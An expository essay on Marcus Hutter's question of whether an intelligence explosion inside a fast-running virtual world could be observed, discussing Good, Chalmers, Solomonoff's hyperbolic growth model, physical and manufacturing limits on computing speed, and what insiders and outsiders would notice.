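# Whether intelligence can explode inside a fast-running virtual world

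## The singularity debate and Hutter's virtual world

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level because each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Many writers call this "the singularity". Most of the debate has been about whether it will happen and what would happen to humans if it did. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) instead imagined the explosion taking place among software agents in a simulated world, on computers that run ever faster, and asked whether anyone inside or outside that world could tell that intelligence had exploded. Hutter's scenario includes a huge increase in speed from the start, but it is much harder to say whether intelligence also increases, and in what sense.

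### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, which would set off an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind. He also held that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

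In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained the step that keeps the process going. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to the one after that.

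Chalmers wanted to put this in a form where a sceptic would have to point to the premise he rejects. He used "AI" for machine intelligence at least at the level of an average human, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

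1. Before long, absent defeaters, AI will exist.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He meant these spans to be conservative, and they were conservative by the field's standards. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, in a 1996 essay whose argument he later stopped endorsing. Writing in 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI was unlikely within three decades but more likely than not before 2100.

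Chalmers's main reason for expecting AI is brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's inner workings on a computer. If the brain is a machine, and people learn to simulate it well enough to reproduce its behaviour, then the simulation is an AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight ought to manage it faster. To get from AI to AI+, he relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since one can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. He concedes that brain emulation is not extendible on its own, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument again. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence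 brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

In Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters", a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using a capacity they really have to create intelligent systems. Defeaters could include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a lack of interest in building successors, or a government ban on building them. Chalmers did not define a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make his conclusion almost trivially true. If intelligence had a ceiling just above the human level, for example, one of his premises would be false, but the ceiling would not count as a defeater.

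### The symposium of 2012

Chalmers gave a plenary talk on the singularity at a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson. At one of the closing parties, he and Uziel Awret agreed that the topic would suit a special edition of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret (2012) recalls in *Introduction* that the plan was to solicit commentaries from philosophers and AI researchers, as well as science fiction writers, futurists and biologists, and that enough came in to fill two issues.

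There were 26 contributions in the end. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, sorted them roughly by their attitude to the whole idea. About four were wholeheartedly in favour, in the sense that their authors thought a singularity likely. Another eleven or so leaned that way, or at least discussed the possibility with sympathy. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven wholly sceptical. (That makes 25. He did not place the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness.)

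Many of the authors wrote by invitation, so the count is no guide to what philosophers or AI researchers in general believed. It also reflects attitudes more than arguments. Chalmers thought that only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics had engaged with his case in any detail.

His sorting by topic is perhaps more useful for placing Hutter. About twelve of the articles were mainly about whether there will be a singularity, or whether there will be AI at all. Only three, including Hutter's, were mainly about what a singularity would be like and what would follow from it. Hutter was also one of the four who were wholeheartedly in favour. He doubts whether anyone could observe an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't dismiss the potential of machines.

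### What Hutter found missing

Hutter, who then worked at the Australian National University and ETH Zürich, belongs to what might be called the universal AI school. Its members, including Shane Legg, study intelligence through Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of prediction and through AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it, but the school uses it as a theoretical standard of perfect intelligence for comparing other agents.

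Hutter wrote that he essentially agreed with all of Chalmers's statements and analysis, and he adopted most of the conclusions without arguing for them again. But he thought Chalmers had not explained what it would *mean* for intelligence to explode.

Chalmers deliberately avoided defining intelligence, because many people doubt that it is a single thing. His argument starts instead from a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. If other capacities that people care about, such as certain kinds of reasoning, rise along with it, then they will all explode together unless something prevents it. Hutter called this clever and mostly agreed, but he complained that it leaves us with no idea what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would look like, or how anyone would recognise one.

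Two of Chalmers's stipulations make the complaint more pressing. He stipulated that speed and intelligence are separate, so a system that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. To set aside worries about consciousness, he also defined intelligence, for his argument, in terms of behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. Now imagine a civilisation of programs whose outputs come faster and faster until no human can interpret them. Their speed does not count as intelligence, so to judge their intelligence by their outputs, someone has to be able to say what makes those outputs more intelligent and not just more numerous. Chalmers argued that if a system's outputs seem superintelligent, it will transform the rest of the world whatever we call it. That is a fair point about machines that act in our world, but it helps less with the programs Hutter had in mind, which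 spend their time acting on each other inside a simulation.

Chalmers and Hutter also use the word "singularity" differently. Chalmers means an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Hutter uses the word strictly, for an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time. Because the quantity must be observable, it matters who is observing it.

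### The virtual world and its assumptions

Hutter considers a virtual world, which he shortens to "vorld". It consists of a simulated environment and the agents who live in it, all running on computers. He suggests picturing something like Second Life, the online world where people build houses and trade goods through their avatars, but inhabited by uploads, which are software copies of human minds made by scanning brains. The vorld starts out much like our world, and then the computers running it get faster and faster.

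Hutter assumes that everything in nature, including the human mind, is something that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could calculate. A sufficiently powerful computer could then simulate any of it. Not everyone in the symposium shared this assumption. According to Awret, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield held that the brain is not computational, and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denied that one can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Such objections are less of a problem for Chalmers, who says that if the brain uses some process that no algorithm captures, engineers might build artificial systems that use it too. It isn't obvious that this reply works for a world that consists entirely of software. Hutter thinks that the assumption is seldom essential to his reasoning and that one could weaken it, though he does not show how.

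Hutter's virtual world has many inhabitants, each with some autonomy. They cooperate and compete for resources, as people do. They may be uploads or programs that never had a human original. Hutter also considers a world with only one mind, or a society so tightly regulated that it amounts to one, but he sets these cases aside because intelligence would have to mean something quite different there.

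Hutter also supposes that the agents are intelligent enough to construct a next generation of more intelligent agents. This assumption grants much of what Good and Chalmers set out to prove, but it doesn't guarantee an explosion, because gains can continue forever and still add up to very little if each is small enough compared with the last. If Chalmers is right that emulation does not by itself lead to more intelligent minds, someone in the virtual world also has to alter the copied minds or invent new ones.

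Hutter also assumes that computing power grows hyperbolically, which is a much stronger assumption than the familiar one of exponential growth. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, so it stays finite however long one waits. Under hyperbolic growth, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit in before a certain date. A simple formula for this is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present time and *T* is the date at which the quantity becomes infinite. If *T* is ten years off, computing power doubles in the first five years, again in the next two and a half, and again in the fifteen months after that. Hutter credits Solomonoff with the argument for expecting such growth, which is that faster computers would do the research that makes the next computers faster. Hutter does not believe that computing power would actually become infinite, because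 the laws of physics will likely prevent it. He thinks that present computers are so far from the physical limits that hyperbolic growth would be a reasonable approximation for many doublings.

Finally, he sets defeaters aside, assuming for the rest of the argument that no war, ban or loss of interest interrupts the process. Like Chalmers, he thinks disinclination is the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one. He keeps open the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit, because that would be a fact about intelligence, and he wants to find out what intelligence is.

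Saying who would notice what requires distinguishing two kinds of observer and two kinds of time. An insider is a software agent who lives in the virtual world and speeds up along with it. An outsider is a biological human who watches at ordinary speed. Real time is measured by a clock outside the computer, while subjective time is measured in an agent's own steps of thought. The two keep pace for an outsider but diverge for an insider. If the computers run an insider's mind a thousand times faster than a human brain, she does a thousand years of thinking while the outsider does one. The speed ratio is the number of units of subjective time that pass for her in one unit of real time. It is a thousand in this example, and it has no upper bound under hyperbolic growth.

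Hutter doubts that the insiders would experience an intelligence explosion if the extra computing power sped up both them and everything around them by the same factor. The outsiders might see the virtual world speeding up for a while, but he expects that it would soon look like random noise to them. Both doubts are open to dispute, and Chalmers, in his reply, is somewhat more inclined to think that people on either side would notice something. If neither group experiences an intelligence explosion, it is unclear whether one has happened. Hutter compares this to a tree that falls in a forest with nobody there to hear it, and he thinks the best way to make progress, and maybe the only way, is to clarify what intelligence is.

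## How computing speed could grow without limit in finite time

Hutter's assumption of hyperbolic growth goes back to *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, in which Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen to the price of computing once machines could do the research that lowers it. In his equations, computing capacity becomes infinite within years or decades of that point. Later writers call this kind of process a speed explosion, meaning a rise in computing speed that takes a finite amount of real time and, in the ideal case, has no upper bound.

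### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff expected AI to pass a series of milestones. The field still lacked a general theory of problem solving, which he thought was the worst bottleneck, and he guessed that it could take anything from one to fifty years to find. A machine with roughly human ability in mathematics, science and industry might follow about a decade later. People could then copy it cheaply, because one machine's memory transfers easily to the next. Within another ten years or so they could have ten thousand copies, enough to match the world's computer scientists. (He put the number of creative people advancing the field at several thousand at most.)

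His equations describe how this mixed community of humans and machines grows. Let *c* be its size, counting the original human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then, with *t* in years:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

According to the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money can buy new machine researchers. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would double *x* every four years, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Combining the two equations gives:

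d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because of the squared term, doubling the community makes it grow about four times as fast once *c* is large, and *c* reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive *R*. Solomonoff puts that date 4.62 years away if *R* is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community. The date is 11.11 years away if *R* is 0.1, and 21.51 years away if *R* is 0.01. (Solving his equation again gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, a difference too small to matter.) Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price.

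Solomonoff thought the middle case was realistic. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand such machines would cost a hundred billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about a hundred million after forty years. Someone who then spent ten million a year would reach what he called the "infinity point" in about eleven years. Based on hardware prices alone, the starting date would be around 2025, but the model also needs a program that can do research as well as a person.

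He did not believe in the infinity. Infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold, he wrote, and he expected the weak point to be the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price falls had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He instead estimated that the community would reach at least a hundred times its original capacity after the eleven years. He added in an afterthought to the paper that brain-equivalent hardware might cost three to ten times as much as he had estimated. But he thought he might also have overestimated, by at least the same factor, the machinery needed to match the profession, since the parts of one large machine can share their work far more fully than separate scientists can.

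### Doubling every two subjective years

Solomonoff's equations have the number of researchers growing, but don't require any of them to think faster. Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, is more relevant to Hutter's virtual world. Hutter quotes it as a succinct statement of "Solomonoff's law", which he considers the most compelling argument for a singularity.

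Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years when humans do the research. Now let human-level AIs do it, running on the computers they design. They still need two years of work for each doubling, but these are subjective years. The first doubling takes two real years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they finish the second in one real year, the third in six months and the fourth in three months. The total is

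2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years because each one takes half of the remaining time. The AIs do two subjective years of work before each doubling, so their total subjective time is infinite.

This version assumes that the AIs keep working at the old speed until a new generation of computers is complete. If they can use every small improvement as soon as they make it, growth becomes continuous. Write *s* for the speed ratio. Speed grows by a constant percentage per subjective year, and *s* subjective years pass in each real year, so its growth rate in real time is proportional to its square:

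d*s*/d*t* = *ks*², with *k* = (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.347

If *s* starts at 1, the solution is *s* = 1/(1 − *kt*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/*k*, or about 2.9 years rather than four. The first doubling now takes about 1.44 real years because the AIs speed up before they complete it, and every later interval shrinks by the same factor. Subjective time up to the real time *t* is −ln(1 − *kt*)/*k*, which also has no upper bound but grows much more slowly than speed. After ten doublings, the speed ratio is 1,024, but the AIs have done only twenty subjective years of research.

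Yudkowsky (2008) returned to this calculation in *Sustained Strong Recursion* to explain why it matters that the researchers themselves run on the chips. Human chip designers already use computers, but he guessed that giving Intel's engineers machines from ten years in the future would barely change their pace. If the engineers were uploads, giving them chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast in real time. At a thousand times human speed, a research problem that held the uploads up for ten subjective years would delay them by less than four days in real time.

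Speed need not double with each generation for the total time to be finite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) reports a result by the roboticist Hans Moravec on how quickly speed must grow. If each generation takes the same subjective time and the *n*th is *n* times as fast as the first, the real intervals shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. The sum is finite if the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast. Moravec's threshold lies between these two growth rates, only slightly above the first.

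The argument is more vulnerable to research getting harder. Suppose each doubling takes 50 per cent more subjective work than the one before. The real intervals are then 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to eight years, so the explosion still happens, but later. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every interval lasts two real years, and faster researchers only maintain the old pace of progress. This is a real worry because, as Ord notes, Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) has needed ever more labour and capital.

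### Adding intelligence to speed

So far the researchers have only become faster. Chalmers regards a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, but he thinks they work particularly well together. In his example, each generation takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The intervals in real time are the same as before, so infinitely many generations fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level.

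After 40 generations, speed has risen 2⁴⁰-fold, or about a trillionfold, while intelligence has risen 1.1⁴⁰-fold, or about 45-fold. The designers have worked for 80 subjective years, and about a ten-thousandth of a second remains of the four real years. Without the gains in speed, the same rise in intelligence would take 80 real years. Intelligence becomes infinite in this example only because rising speed fits infinitely many small improvements into a finite time.

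One can therefore infer very little from the infinity about the size of the improvements. A gain of 1 per cent per generation would also lead to infinite intelligence at the four-year mark, although after 40 generations it would have raised intelligence by only about half. The arithmetic of speed cannot establish whether even a small percentage gain could repeat indefinitely, or what it would mean to be 45 times as intelligent.

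### The time it takes to build a computer

The doubling series assumes that a new computer is available as soon as it is designed. By the eleventh generation, design and construction together have to fit into about 17 hours, and by the twenty-first into a minute. The virtual world is software, but its hardware has to be built in the real world. Hutter expects machines and robots in real factories to build it, using the insiders' blueprints for better computers and factories.

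Now add one real month to every generation for building and installing the new hardware, however fast the designers think. A month is generous by present standards, since an advanced chip usually spends longer than that in the factory. After *n* generations, the elapsed time in months is

48(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + *n*.

The first part never exceeds 48 months, but the second grows without limit, so infinitely many generations can no longer pass in a finite time.

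| Generations completed | Speed ratio | Intelligence, at +10% each | Subjective years of design work | Real months, no delay | Real months, one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 24 | 25 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.6 | 10 | 46.5 | 51.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.6 | 20 | just under 48 | 58 |
| 20 | about a million | 6.7 | 40 | just under 48 | 68 |
| 40 | about a trillion | 45 | 80 | just under 48 | 88 |

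From the sixth generation on, building the hardware takes longer than designing it. Design time soon becomes negligible, and speed then doubles about once a month. This growth is exponential, so speed and subjective time both stay finite at every date. At a speed ratio of a million, the insiders wait more than 80,000 subjective years for each month of manufacturing.

They could use that time to design something much better than a computer that is twice as fast. Growth could then be faster than exponential, but it would still not become infinite at any finite date. Ord proves that this holds whenever a generation must take some minimum real time, because only finitely many generations can then occur before any given date, and each can add only a finite amount. For growth to become infinite, the generation time has to approach zero quickly enough for all the generation times to have a finite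 sum. Delays of one month, half a month, a third of a month and so on shrink too slowly, because they add up to infinity. Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero.

A defender of the speed explosion can reply that better robots would shorten the month. Yudkowsky made room for this in his version by assuming that the uploads' sensors and manipulators speed up at the same rate as their minds. If they don't, he added, progress in sensors and manipulators sets the pace. He also disclaimed the whole scenario as unrealistic, partly because somebody would be bound to try making the uploads more intelligent as well as faster. But neither faster robots nor more intelligent designers remove the problem as long as some part of making a computer takes a minimum amount of real time. (Whether better algorithms could do without new hardware is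 a separate matter.)

### How far away the physical limits are

Physics also rules out infinite computing speed, but only much further along. Three of the researchers Hutter cites on this point calculated numerical limits. Hans Bremermann divided the energy contained in a given mass, *mc*², by Planck's constant, which relates energy to frequency. For one kilogram, this gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits processed per second. Seth Lloyd used a theorem about how quickly a quantum system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. For one kilogram, it gives about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations per second, if all of its mass-energy is used for computing. Jacob Bekenstein's limit applies to memory. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, puts it at around 10⁴³ bits for a system with a mass of one kilogram and a size of one metre.

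Present hardware is far below these figures. An advanced AI processor weighing something like a kilogram performs roughly 10¹⁶ low-precision arithmetic operations per second. Each operation takes many elementary steps, so a fairer figure is perhaps 10¹⁸. Lloyd's limit is higher by a factor of several times 10³², or about 110 doublings. The gap for memory is somewhat smaller. A kilogram of solid-state storage holds perhaps 10¹⁶ bits, which is below Bekenstein's limit by a factor of about 10²⁷. These comparisons are rough, but an error of a factor of a thousand would change the result by only ten doublings.

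In the undelayed series, 110 doublings take 220 subjective years of research and would finish about 10⁻²⁵ seconds before the four-year mark, an interval shorter than light needs to cross a proton. Hutter is right that physics leaves room for many doublings, but the simple series would stop describing any real process long before reaching that limit. Construction time becomes the main constraint after about five doublings. Even with the one-month delay, 110 doublings would take only a little over thirteen years, if engineers could find a way to make each one.

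These limits apply to total computing power, but a single mind may reach a different limit sooner. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, and light is about three million times faster. If an emulation runs on a computer the size of a brain, and its signals have to cover the same distances, it can't run more than about three million times as fast as the original, which is between 21 and 22 doublings. To go further, the computer has to shrink or the mind has to work differently. Turning the whole Earth into computers would add about 82 doublings to total computing power, but the extra matter could only run more minds or bigger ones without making any of them faster.

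A growth model can be useful even if it predicts an infinity that can't happen. Sandberg compares such models with theories of gravity, whose equations also contain infinities but still work well elsewhere. He thinks a model should be judged by how well it fits the past and present. There is little evidence of that kind for the doubling series, because no researchers have yet run as software on the chips they design.

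### Hanson's growth modes

A milder forecast has some historical support. The economist Robin Hanson describes the past as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, with abrupt changes between them. Hutter reports that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Sandberg gives similar doubling times for the first two eras, 224,000 and 909 years, but 6.3 years for the present one, based on an earlier fit by Hanson to about two million years of estimated output.

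By Hutter's figures, growth became about 280 times as fast at the first change and 60 times as fast at the second. A third change of similar size would reduce a doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Applying the ratios in Sandberg's set to a doubling time of 6.3 years gives between nine and sixteen days. Roughly this calculation leads to the forecast that Hutter takes from Hanson, in which superhuman intelligence leads to a virtual economy that doubles every month or perhaps every week. Hutter also mentions a smaller step, in which computers come to dominate the economy and it doubles along with them, about every 18 months to two years.

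Two earlier changes are weak evidence for the size of a third. But the historical record doesn't clearly favour a hyperbola either. Sandberg reports that Hanson tried a hyperbolic curve and found that it fit worse than a small number of exponentials. But the economist Michael Kremer found that the human population's growth rate had historically been proportional to its size, as hyperbolic growth requires. Population has not followed that curve since about 1970.

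The one-month hardware delay also produces a monthly doubling, although the month there was only an illustration. The two forecasts differ in what grows. In Hanson's economic model of machine intelligence, which Sandberg also describes, growth speeds up because factories can make machine workers to meet demand, while humans have to grow up first. The number of minds rises very quickly, so a virtual economy could double every month without any of its inhabitants thinking faster.

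## What the inhabitants would notice

What the inhabitants of a virtual world would notice depends on whether extra computing power makes it faster or more crowded. Hutter considers three cases. In the first, the world gets no extra power. In the second, the extra power speeds up the agents and their surroundings by the same factor. In the third, it all goes into adding more agents. The table splits the second case in two, because inhabitants who can see the outside world would notice different things from those who can't.

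| Use of computing power | What an insider notices | Whether individuals grow more intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | An ordinary history of inventions, fashions and perhaps sudden collapses | Only through better algorithms, and Hutter doubts that these would lead to an explosion |
| Everything faster, no view of the outside | Exactly what she would notice with fixed power | As with fixed power |
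| Everything faster, with a view of the outside | The same, except that the outside world slows towards a halt | As with fixed power |
| More agents, none of them faster | A growing population and more inventions every year | Only up to a limit, though the society as a whole might go further |

Hutter expects a virtual world running on fixed computing power to develop much as ours does. Its inhabitants could copy objects almost effortlessly and direct the evolution of their own kind. But they couldn't build ever faster computers, because anything they build is part of the simulation and draws on the same supply of processing power. If they knew the program that runs their world, their physicists would have no fundamental theory left to look for. Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible here, even if the inhabitants improve their own algorithms, but he doesn't argue for this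 judgement. Anyone who expects a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms on fixed hardware, will disagree.

### Why nobody inside can detect a uniform speed-up

Hutter says that if an insider's thoughts and surroundings speed up at the same rate, nothing changes for her. One can prove this in a few lines. Let *s*₀ be the complete state of the virtual world at the start, including the contents of every inhabitant's mind, and let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the states that follow. A program *F* computes each state from the one before:

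*s*ₙ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₙ)

The host computer takes some amount of real time to compute each step. It may take an hour for one step and a billionth of a second for the next, but this duration does not appear in the formula. Two hosts that start from the same *s*₀ therefore produce the same *s*₁, whatever their speeds. Since they have the same *s*₁, they also produce the same *s*₂, and so on for every later state. Now consider anything that might reveal a speed-up to an insider, such as a clock reading, an entry in a diary or a feeling that time is flying that she could mention to a friend. All of these are part of some state *s*ₙ, so they are the same on a fast host as on a slow one. (If the program uses chance, the argument applies to the probabilities.)

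In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, the AI researcher Schmidhuber (1997) imagines an extreme case, in which a Great Programmer's computer runs every computable universe by switching among them. The first universe gets every second instruction, the second gets every second one of those that remain, and so on, so the tenth gets only one instruction in 1,024. Its creatures don't notice the waiting. They live by what Schmidhuber calls "local time" and don't know how many instructions each of their time steps takes.

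The proof covers what insiders can remember, measure or report. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the physical process behind a computation could still hold that life on a faster host feels different. But no insider could report the difference, because her words are part of the states too. Hutter believes that consciousness survives a change of substrate, such as the move from a brain to a computer.

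Hutter's first two cases are therefore the same from within. A sealed world that speeds up uniformly has the same history as one with fixed computing power, only on different real dates, and each insider still gets the same amount of computing per subjective year. So if Hutter is right that intelligence is unlikely to explode with fixed power, speeding everything up will not make an explosion more likely, except by fitting more subjective years into the time before the computers wear out or somebody switches them off.

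Hyperbolic growth would give the inhabitants infinitely many subjective years, but their intelligence could not rise endlessly if the extra power only increased speed. A memory of *N* bits has only 2^*N* possible states, so a sealed world with a fixed memory and no true randomness must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. This could take an extremely long time, and the inhabitants would not know that they had lived it all before. An endless rise in intelligence would require infinitely many different states, so the host would also have to keep adding memory.

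### Looking out, and the inverse black hole

The proof assumes that nothing from outside affects the next state. A camera pointed at the real world breaks this assumption, because the picture that arrives at a given step depends on how much real time the host took to reach that step. At a speed ratio of 1,000, an insider watching an outside clock would see the second hand move about once every 17 minutes, and at a ratio of a million, once in more than eleven days. Outsiders would seem slower to her, as Hutter says, but no less intelligent.

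In the undelayed doubling series, in which infinitely many doublings fit into four real years, the insiders see the outside calendar approach a date that it never reaches. Four years remain at the start, about 34 hours after 20 subjective years, and about two minutes after 40. An insider who was young when the computers began to speed up would see the outside world nearly stop within her working life. If every new computer takes at least a month to build, the outside world still slows down, but it never stops completely.

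Hutter calls this the inverse of falling into a black hole. The Schwarzschild radius is the boundary around a black hole inside which not even light can escape. An astronaut who falls in crosses this boundary and hits the singularity at the centre in a finite time by her own watch. An observer at a safe distance sees her slow down as she approaches the boundary and never sees her cross it. In the virtual world, the insiders have an infinite future that passes in a finite time for the outsiders, and the insiders see the outsiders slow down. Awret points out that the astronaut notices nothing special as she crosses the boundary, and that an insider may likewise enter a singularity without knowing it. The comparison is only about time, though. Nothing traps the insiders, and the outsiders could slow the computers down again.

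Hutter's scenario more or less requires the inhabitants to have a view of the outside, because they design the computers that speed them up and send the blueprints to factories in the real world. If the factories reply at all, the inhabitants will know that faster machines are on the way, and they can work out their speed ratio from how long the replies take. Hutter's claim is provable for a sealed world, but he doesn't expect anyone to build one.

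### Chalmers's reply and a test of progress

Chalmers accepts that insiders might be unable to detect a uniform speed explosion, but he expects that in practice the speedup would not be uniform. Some processes in the virtual world would probably not speed up, and insiders could compare themselves with those. He also thinks that changes in algorithms would make a qualitative difference that insiders could notice even during a speed explosion.

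Whether the first point holds depends on how the host works. Suppose one part of the simulation runs on an old, slow machine. If the host waits for that part before moving to the next state, everyone inside slows down together, so the insiders never find out. They can detect the slow part only if the host lets the rest go on without it. When a computer can't keep up, some video games slow down entirely, while others skip some of the work to stay on schedule.

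A host that always waits would waste most of its new speed, so Chalmers is probably right that the speed-up would be uneven. Hutter partly agrees, calling his cases caricatures and expecting a real virtual world to contain both faster and slower inhabitants. An insider who runs ten times as fast as her neighbours lives ten years while they live one, so society seems to her to progress at a tenth of its usual rate. A neighbour who stays slow while everyone else speeds up sees society progress faster than usual, and is in much the same position as a human outsider. Hutter says this variety does not change his conclusion that an intelligence explosion *might* be unobservable. He is right, but that conclusion is much weaker than showing that nobody could observe one.

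The insiders could test Chalmers's second point. When their world begins, they could set aside some hard problems, then every ten subjective years give some inhabitants one subjective day to solve as many as they can. If only the host has become faster, the scores will stay the same, because a subjective day still contains the same number of steps. If the scores rise, something other than speed has improved. A test lasting one *real* day could not distinguish these cases, because the scores would rise in both.

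The answers to the test might leak, later generations might simply be better educated, and eventually everyone would get full marks. But the insiders can keep backup copies of people, which human psychologists can't. They could wake a copy from the first year, give her the same schooling as everyone else, and let her take a newly written test alongside her descendants. If she does much worse, neither leaked answers nor better schools can explain it. The test might still not show how far ahead her descendants are, because it can't measure the gap once she scores zero and they score full marks. The insiders could partly get around this by comparing each generation only with the one just before it.

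The inhabitants might measure an explosion in this way without feeling it. Chalmers, replying to Hanson, mentions the Flynn effect, the tendency of IQ scores to rise by about three points per decade. People discovered it from test results, and hardly anyone who lived through it felt their generation getting cleverer. Chalmers's example of a combined explosion, in which intelligence rises by 10 per cent every two subjective years, would be far harder to miss. Over a working life of 40 subjective years, intelligence would rise almost sevenfold, though it is unclear exactly what that means. An insider who kept her original mind would be unable to follow her younger colleagues. One who accepted every improvement would remember struggling with things that she now finds easy.

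Even so, it might not feel like an explosion to her. In the undelayed series, those 40 years of steady improvement pass in just under four years of real time, with half of them in the last day and a half. The improvement is explosive when measured from outside, but she experiences it as a long and eventful career. Hutter says insiders should enjoy progress at a "normal" subjective pace. If their world is sealed, they can find out how much more intelligent they have become but not how little real time it took. Hutter's conclusion that individuals would not experience an intelligence explosion even if there was one goes too far, because he has shown only that speed alone gives them nothing to experience. If their minds also improve, they can measure the improvement, and they will probably feel it if it is large enough within a lifetime.

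### More agents and the super-organism

If the extra power only adds more agents, subjective time does not speed up relative to real time. Hutter argues that each agent's intelligence then remains bounded, because its computing power is fixed and better algorithms can only do so much with it. The society still grows, and makes more inventions per year as it does.

The inhabitants could, in principle, witness a singularity in Hutter's strict sense only if their population grew hyperbolically and nobody sped up. The singularity would then be a few years away by their own clocks, and they could count their neighbours and watch the number rise towards infinity. Physics would stop the growth first, but they would certainly have noticed it by then. If everything sped up without limit instead, the date at which speed becomes infinite would be infinitely far away in subjective time, so they would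 never reach it.

Whether the inhabitants would be noticing a rise in intelligence depends on whether the whole society can be treated as a single mind, or super-organism. Hutter accepts that ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than a lone ant or bee, but he doubts that this trend continues without limit as groups grow. He also sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part, though he cites no evidence on this. According to Awret, Hanson takes nearly the opposite view and thinks an intelligence explosion should be tracked by collective achievements. Hanson holds that the intelligence of human communities has grown over the past 100,000 years by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human. If so, a super-organism has already gone through something like an intelligence explosion while its members mostly carried on with their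 ordinary lives.

An old result in the theory of voting supports both sides. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98 per cent of the time, and larger groups do better still. But the easiest way to add voters in a virtual world is to copy one, and identical copies make identical mistakes, so a million of them are no wiser than the original. Voting also only helps to choose between answers that somebody has already thought of. A larger society can search for more answers at once, which is probably the better reason to expect more from it, but its members then have to find the good ideas among the rest. They can't all talk to each other, because a thousand agents form about half a million pairs and a million agents form about 500 billion. Hutter's doubt seems reasonable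 for a crowd of copies, but it is weaker for a society whose members specialise, as Hanson's example of human history suggests.

### Whether we are insiders ourselves

If virtual people can't detect the computer that runs them, perhaps we can't either. In *Innocence Lost* (2002), Dainton argued that anyone who thinks a computer could have experiences like ours must accept that their own might come from a simulation. In a later symposium paper, according to Awret's *On singularities and simulations* (2012), he concluded that this may be a good deal more likely than it seems. Both papers draw on Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which starts from the idea that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us, then most people like us are simulated. Bostrom has put the probability that we are simulated at around 20 per cent, according to Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*,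 and Godfrey-Smith (2023) reports that Chalmers gives such scenarios about 25 per cent.

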